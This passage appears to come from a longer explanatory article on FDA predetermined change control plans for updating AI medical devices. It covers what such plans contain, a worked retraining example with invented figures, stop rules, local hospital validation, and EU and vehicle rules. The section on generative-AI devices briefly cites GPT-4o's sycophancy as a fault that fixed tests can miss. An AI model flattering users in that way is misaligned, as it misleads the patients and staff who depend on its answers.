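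Without FDA review of each update, a model could get much worse through a series of small changes. Suppose a model finds 92% of tumours, and its manufacturer may release any version that scores at most one percentage point lower than the last. No single update would look serious, but after ten of them the model could find only 82% of tumours and would no longer be the product the FDA approved.

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer applying to sell a device describes the updates it plans to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those updates without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea for AI in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The law covers every type of device, as FDA staff explained in a webinar.

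### What a plan contains

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It calls for the same three parts as the FDA's 2024 edition, which sets them out in detail:

1. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes and the performance each should reach. It also states how often updates will come, whether they install automatically and whether every site gets the same version.
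2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The protocol has four parts of its own:

| Part | What the manufacturer sets out |
|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data will come from, who decides the right answers, and how test data will stay separate from training data |
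| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as drift or a certain amount of new data |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, pass limits and statistical tests |
| Update procedures | How updates reach users, what users learn about them, and how the manufacturer monitors the results |

To prevent a gradual decline, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the previous version. In the tumour example, a limit of 1 point below the original would block a second 1-point loss. The reference point can still move, because many devices reach the American market by showing that they are equivalent to one already on sale. If a manufacturer changes a device under its plan and later gets the changed version cleared in a new submission, other manufacturers can show equivalence to that version.

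The manufacturer does not have to make any of the planned changes. But if it makes one without following the plan, the device will generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can take legal action, including seizure. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

### Which changes fit

A plan can cover retraining that improves performance on the same kind of data, new sources of that data, and some adjustments for a subgroup of the approved patients. The device's intended use has to stay the same. The FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices, including these four:

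| Device | Fits the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive care | Fewer false alarms, while still detecting nearly as many real emergencies | Predicting an emergency before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analysis for primary care | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the planned specification | A thermal camera, or a version for patients to use |
| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining, if the manufacturer judges the results against a different standard from the planned one |
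| Feeding-tube check on chest X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs as well |

In the last example, the model was as accurate at finding collapsed lungs as at finding misplaced tubes. Using it to find collapsed lungs still requires a new submission, because the FDA approved neither that purpose nor the tests for it. The ventilator example shows that even when a change is listed, the manufacturer has to carry out the tests it promised.

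The device's label should state that the device has a plan for updates, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the FDA recommends that the label describe what changed, the data behind the change and the device's current performance. The label should leave out planned changes that are not yet in the user's version, because including them could mislead users. A public summary should outline the planned changes and the criteria they must meet, without revealing trade secrets.

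Hospitals get less say over when they update. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can refuse an update and whether there is a plan for returning to the previous version, but it does not require a right of refusal or a rollback plan. A hospital that wants either should put it in the purchase contract.

### Retraining a model for new scanners

Suppose the company behind the feeding-tube software wants it to work with two more X-ray machines. The FDA's example has no figures, so the ones here are invented. The original model finds 92% of misplaced tubes. The plan allows a drop of 5 percentage points, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the updated model's detection rate must lie above 87% on both the old and the new machines. The plan also limits how often the model may flag a correctly placed tube.

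The company retrains the model and tests it on images from hospitals that supplied no training data:

| Test | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes found, new machines | Above 87% | 364 of 400 (91%) | 88.2–93.8% | Pass |
| Misplaced tubes found, old machines | Above 87% | 356 of 400 (89%) | 85.9–92.1% | Fail |
| Correctly placed tubes flagged | Below 12% | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 7.2–10.8% | Pass |

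The model has learned the new machines, but its performance on the old ones may have fallen too far. If the company had combined the two sets of misplaced tubes, the result would have been 720 of 800, or 90%, with an interval from 87.9% to 92.1%, and the update would have passed.

Under the stop rule the FDA recommends, the company records the failed test and does not release the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged batch of image files. It should not keep retraining until a version passes. If each inadequate version has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Reusing the same test images makes the problem worse.

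The plan can include a second stop rule for after release. For instance, a hospital could go back to the old version if the new one misses more than 15 of the first 100 misplaced tubes confirmed there. The chance of this rollback is less than 1% if the new version's true detection rate is still 92%, and 87% if the rate at that hospital has fallen to 80%. A small hospital might need years to see 100 misplaced tubes, so it would have to combine its results with those of similar hospitals.

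### Few plans and fewer published results

Of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were in radiology, where new scanners and large collections of images make retraining relatively easy to plan. Neurology had four and anaesthesiology three. These figures don't include the updates made under the plans, so they don't show whether plans bring repairs to patients sooner.

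The manufacturer of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has published a test of an update made under its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, with no patient's data in both the training and test sets, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

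Such publications depend largely on the manufacturer. An update under a plan needs no new submission, so the FDA does not normally publish a new summary. The manufacturer has to summarise past updates if it later applies for another change, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether those updates were adequate. Independent researchers therefore have little evidence of how often an update that passed its tests did worse in use.

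### What hospitals have to contribute

An update can pass overall and still fail at one hospital. Suppose 380 of the 400 test images of misplaced tubes come from four large hospitals and 20 from a small one. The model finds 357 of the 380 and 13 of the 20. Its overall score is 92.5%, which passes easily, but its score at the small hospital is 65%. With so few images, the true score there could be from 41% to 85%, and even 85% is below the limit. The model may do worse there because the hospital has older machines, sicker patients or a different brand of tube.

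A model can also become less useful at one site without becoming less accurate. If m is the share of tubes that are misplaced, s the share of those that the model finds, and f the share of correctly placed tubes that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = s × m / [s × m + f × (1 − m)]

If the system flags 92% of misplaced tubes and 9% of correctly placed ones, about 53% of its flags are correct at a hospital where one tube in ten is misplaced. At a hospital where only one in 50 is misplaced, 17% are correct. Radiologists there might start to ignore the flags, since five in six would be false.

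The FDA recommends testing on data from several sites that did not supply the training data, but a particular hospital may resemble none of those sites, and it often cannot tell from public documents whether it does. Among the 168 devices from 2024, the public summaries reported patients' sex for 43.5% and their race or ethnicity for 15.5%.

The hospital therefore needs to validate each update locally. It can run the new version in shadow on recent images from each of its machines and compare the results with its radiologists' readings. For later updates, the manufacturer needs some of those images, the confirmed position of each tube, and a warning when the hospital replaces a machine or changes its settings. Only the hospital can connect an image with what later happened to the patient. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that sharing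 this data raises questions of consent, privacy law and licensing.

This work has to continue after the update. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline, because such a decline is not a reportable event. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues compare continuous monitoring with the routine quality checks on imaging equipment, which hospitals already staff and pay for. A small hospital could start by adding a fixed set of test images to those checks, which would serve the same purpose as the message assistant's probe questions.

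A plan may also allow different versions at different sites, as in the FDA's ventilator example. That could help the small hospital with the unusual tubes. But each version then has fewer users, and good results at one hospital become weaker evidence for the others.

### Foreseen changes in Europe and in vehicles

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's law on medical devices. A manufacturer could therefore have to judge the same update by two standards. A proposed reform of the device law would add plans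 like the FDA's. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* suggests that these plans may do little for the most innovative products, because manufacturers often cannot anticipate the changes when they apply.

Vehicle regulators approve the manufacturer's process for making updates instead of a list of changes. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply, a carmaker must show that it can identify the software in each vehicle, assess how an update affects approved systems, and tell owners what is changing. If an update affects something the authority approved, such as the brakes, the carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing it. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or to a safe state. This requirement doesn't protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle worse at recognising pedestrians.

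### Can a plan cover a general-purpose model?

Suppose a company wants to sell the hospital's message assistant as a medical device, using a language model it rents from another company. Its plan could describe replacing the model with its successor in one line, but the replacement could change any of the assistant's behaviours. The company also could not complete the protocol's sections on training data and retraining, because the other company does that work.

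In August 2026, the FDA asked for advice on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change its policy. The comment period ended on 19 October, and American and British regulators were still working on suitable rules that month, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA sees change control plans as one possible way to manage some of these updates. The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes made by the model's developer.

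One possibility is to define the permitted range by results, so that any successor could replace the model if the finished assistant passed the same tests as the original. The FDA is considering repeated tests of this kind and wants to evaluate the product as patients and staff will use it, not the underlying model alone. This could work for urgency labels, because they are easy to check in large numbers. The FDA would look for labels that are too urgent as well as those that are not urgent enough, since sending everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

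Drafted replies are much harder to cover. A fixed set of tests can miss a fault that nobody anticipated, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticises the FDA for not discussing how a manufacturer should set acceptance criteria when outputs vary so much, and argues that the FDA should have addressed this question first. The objection is strong because a plan without good acceptance criteria would allow almost any change.

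A company can avoid some of the difficulty by giving the model less to decide. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an UpDoc product, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation and passes facts to a fixed protocol. With that design, an update might make the conversation worse without changing the protocol's rules. The model could still misunderstand a patient and pass on the wrong facts.

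The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would confidentially give the agency information such as the origin of its training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Companies that build on the model could refer to the file without seeing the confidential information, but would still have to prove that their own products were safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to take part. Hospitals and device companies could give them an incentive by preferring models that have a file.

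Another proposal is to accept less certainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, supports this because a study before release measures only one version on one group of patients. It suggests rerunning tests every night to catch unannounced changes to the model. Patients would still bear the risk of faults the tests miss. Lenz adds that the FDA has long said it might accept this trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to do so.

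Even a good plan depends on the company being able to refuse an update. The feeding-tube company trains its own model, so it can keep selling the old version when a new one fails. A company that rents a model loses that option when the developer retires the old version. If the replacement then fails its tests, the stop rule would leave hospitals with no assistant unless a second model had already passed.
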